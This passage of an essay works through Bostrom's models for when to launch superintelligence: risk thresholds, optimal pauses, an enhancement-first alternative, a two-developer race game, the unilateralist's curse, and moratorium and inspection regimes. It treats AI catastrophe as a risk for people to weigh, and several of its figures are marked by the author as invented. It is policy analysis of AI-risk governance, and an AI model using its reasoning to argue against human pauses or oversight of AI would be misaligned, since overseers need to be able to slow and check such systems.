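*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit would be 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life of the same quality, the limit would be 33%. The 97% figure therefore comes almost entirely from the assumption that superintelligence would end aging.

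### How long to wait for safer AI

People also have the option of launching later, after safety research has lowered the risk. Waiting has a price, because at Bostrom's death rate about one person in forty dies each year. Solving his model shows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *λ*),

where *λ* is the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk. With no progress at all, this gives the same 97% as before. If research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, they should launch at a risk of 69%, and if it removes 10%, at 19%. At 50% a year, they should wait until the risk is 3.4%.

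Long waits make sense only when research reduces the risk at an intermediate rate. Starting from a 50% risk, people should launch immediately if research removes 1% of the risk a year, because such slow progress doesn't justify the deaths that would occur during a delay. They should wait 9.4 years at a rate of 10%, but only 3.9 years at a rate of 50%, because research would have removed most of the risk by then.

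Bostrom then adds three refinements. A discount rate of 3% a year makes distant centuries of life count for less, so people have less reason to hurry. Better quality of life after the launch gives them more reason to hurry. Concave utility makes it less attractive to gamble a normal lifespan for a very long one. The table shows the best delay in each case when research removes 10% of the risk a year.

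| Model | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety progress only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also with life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also with concave utility | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

None of these delays is long enough for a child conceived today to reach the age of twenty.

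### A pause once AI is available

The later parts of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* distinguish the years before anyone can build the AI from a deliberate pause between building and deploying it. Researchers should learn fastest at the start of the pause, when they can first study the real system and use it in their work. In Bostrom's scenarios, research removes risk at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, then at 25% for a year, at 5% or 10% for five years, and at 2% after that. The first 1.3 years of a pause would cut the risk by nearly half.

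In one scenario, AI is five years away and research removes 5% of the risk each year until then. The best pause is about nine months if the initial risk is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and 2.2 years if it is 80%. If people could also shorten the five-year wait, then at an initial risk of 50% they should skip it and still pause for 1.3 years at the end, a policy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

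The best length of pause also depends on the background death rate. If that rate fell to 0.07% a year when AI became available, the best pause at an initial risk of 50% would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3. Bostrom thinks a sudden change is more likely to raise the rate, because systems just short of superintelligence could spread biological weapons or provoke a war.

In the last model, nobody knows the initial risk, which is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has lowered the risk by another fifth, and update their beliefs after each pass or fail. The best plan is then a rule for responding to the results instead of a fixed launch date. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause from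 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%, but people are still better off on average. The model assumes that the reliability of the tests is known, so it doesn't cover cases where nobody knows how many bad systems would pass.

### What an enhancement stage would change

Bostrom's model has no enhancement stage and counts only people alive now. On his assumptions, only 47% of them would survive a thirty-year wait for enhanced adults. The next table adds this wait to his simplest model and shows the AI risk above which waiting would raise the life expectancy of today's people. It leaves out ordinary safety progress and any danger from enhancement itself.

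| Wait for enhanced adults | If they remove all AI risk | If they halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 38% | 55% |
| 30 years | 51% | 67% |

The earlier sequence calculation, which counted the chance of a good future for humanity, gave corresponding limits of 14.5% and 25%. So at an AI risk of 40%, enhancement first is better for humanity, but launching now is better for most of the people who would have to agree to wait.

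Ordinary safety progress widens the gap. Suppose the risk starts at 40% and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The best wait for people now alive is then about 7 years. If the only downside of waiting were a background risk to humanity of 0.35% a year, the rate used earlier, the best wait would be about 24 years, and the risk at launch would be 3%. Children conceived at the start of that wait would be adults by its end, but ordinary research would already have removed most of the risk. Enhancement therefore adds most when ordinary research is slow.

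People who are even slightly generous toward future generations would accept a much longer delay than purely selfish people. A commenter who reprogrammed the model found that, if the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, purely selfish people would wait 8 months. People willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations would wait 11 years, and could still expect to live about another thousand years.

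### Objections to counting only the living

Häggström is appalled by the model. He complains that leaving out future generations lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions while still publishing them, and that counting years of life ignores what people want. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, because he thinks a step this momentous should have the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

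Bostrom answered similar complaints in the discussion below the online version of the paper. He wrote that he would not defend the focus on living people as correct, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and its implications are worth knowing. As for consent, an analysis of the odds can inform a patient's decision about surgery without replacing it. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on present citizens than on future ones. Another commenter replied that spending less on future people is very different from being indifferent to whether there are any, which seems right.

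One objection to the 97% figure is that the model counts only expected years of life, so a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second option, and the first is worse for anyone who cares about future generations, because it could leave nobody to have children. Bostrom replied that he meant the condition to show only when life expectancy rises, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberate killing differently from letting technology advance.

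A more technical objection is that the paper calculates how lower death rates would change the best launch date but never estimates how likely such rates are without superintelligence, although it models safety progress in great detail. In the simple model, with research removing 10% of the risk each year, halving the death rate would lower the acceptable risk at launch from 19% to 10%. Starting from a 50% risk, it would lengthen the best wait from 9.4 years to about 15. Bostrom agreed that longevity medicine, or preserving people at very low temperatures for later revival, would be a good way to reduce the harm of waiting. But he noted that longevity medicine has progressed slowly and that hardly anyone signs up for preservation. He gave no probability that death rates would fall, so the objection stands.

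### A race between two developers

So far a single decision maker has chosen the date. Suppose instead that two developers could each build AI now, and both accept the midpoint of the sequence calculation with a *k* of 0.5. The chance of a good outcome is then about 68% if both wait for enhancement and 60% if either builds now. Suppose also that the first to build receives a private gain of *g* points, perhaps in profit or power, and that each is equally likely to be first if both build. All these figures are invented.

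| | Rival holds | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 68 | 60 |
| Build | 60 + *g* | 60 + *g*/2 |

If the rival holds, holding is better as long as *g* is below 8. If the rival builds, holding achieves nothing, so building is better for any positive *g*. When *g* is positive but below 8, both developers holding and both building are therefore stable outcomes, and the developers need to trust each other to hold. A developer should hold if the rival is more than 33% likely to hold when *g* is 4, or more than 60% likely when *g* is 6.

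If the gain *g* is above 8, building is better for a developer whatever the rival does. Between 8 and 16, both developers would prefer that both held, but neither has a reason to hold. A penalty can restore the agreement if the expected penalty is greater than *g* − 8. For example, with a gain of 20 and a penalty of 30, inspectors would need more than a 40% chance of catching a developer who builds.

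The table omits the damage done by racing. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled teams that can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), and found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger. If racing lowered the 60 to 50 when both developers build, a developer would rather let the rival build alone than join in, unless *g* were above 20. Enmity weakens this restraint. If *g* is 12, racing is worth 56, so a developer who considers the rival's success worth 10 points less than its own would race rather than accept 50.

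Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. This complicates inspections, which have to show each side that the other is holding off. As far as possible, inspectors should confirm that large training runs have stopped without revealing how close anyone had come to success.

### When one optimist is enough

The developers in the game agree about the odds, but real developers may not. One who puts the AI risk at 10% sees a 90% chance of a good outcome from building and an 81% chance from holding, so it would build even with no private gain. One who uses maxmin over a risk range of 10% to 70% compares the worst-case chances of a good outcome, which are 30% from building and 55.6% from holding, and would hold until *g* reached about 26.

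Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the danger in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step that affects everybody, the most optimistic of them decides whether it is taken. Suppose building early is really 8 points worse than holding, and each developer's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. A lone developer would wrongly judge building early to be better 21% of the time. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is 38% with two developers, 70% with five and 91% with ten.

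If five developers built only when a majority thought it wise, the chance of error would fall to about 7%. But developers read the same research, so their errors are partly shared. This makes a lone optimist less likely, but it also makes a majority vote less reliable.

The unilateralist's curse applies to enhancement as well, since one clinic could edit embryos even if everyone else thought it shouldn't. The problem is reversed when every regulator has a veto, because the most pessimistic one then decides and may block a useful technology.

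### Laws and agreements

Current law comes closer to enforcing AI first than enhancement first. No law in force would hold AI back for decades. American state laws on advanced AI mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission order a dangerous general-purpose model off the market, but only in Europe. Germline editing faces much stricter rules. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention forbids heritable changes to the genome in the countries that have ratified it, and China's criminal law has covered the implantation of edited embryos since 2021. In the United States, Congress has used spending laws since 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of germline editing. A government that wanted enhancement first would have to change both sets of rules, and the enhanced children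 would then need twenty years to grow up.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares several ways to pause AI. A leading developer could use its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new authority, but it ends when a rival catches up. Bostrom puts present leads at a few months, which might cover the start of his short pause but is too short for human enhancement. A government moratorium could last longer, though it might exempt the military or move the work abroad. Two countries could suspend large training runs while inspectors checked that the biggest data centers were idle. A worldwide ban could last longest, but it might require an oppressive system of control, or become permanent because each new group of officials found its own reasons for delay.

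A ban that lasts decades also has to keep up with technical progress. Plan A, the 2026 proposal for licensed data centers in two countries, would leave about 1.5% of existing chips untracked. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed each year (an invented rate), those chips could do after six years about what all of today's chips can do now. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want their global ban to cover research into better algorithms as well as hardware. That would close the gap in principle, but inspectors would find such research much harder to detect than data centers.

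An agreement can be worth trying even if it might not last. Suppose it collapses halfway through a thirty-year wait, before any enhanced adults can help. With the same invented figures, the chance of a good outcome would be about 54%, compared with 60% for building AI at once and 68% for enhancement first if the agreement lasts. Enhancement first is therefore better if the agreement has at least a 41% chance of lasting, which means a chance of collapse below about 3% a year. If enhanced humans cut the AI risk by only 30% instead of half, the chance of collapse would have to be below about 0.8% a year.
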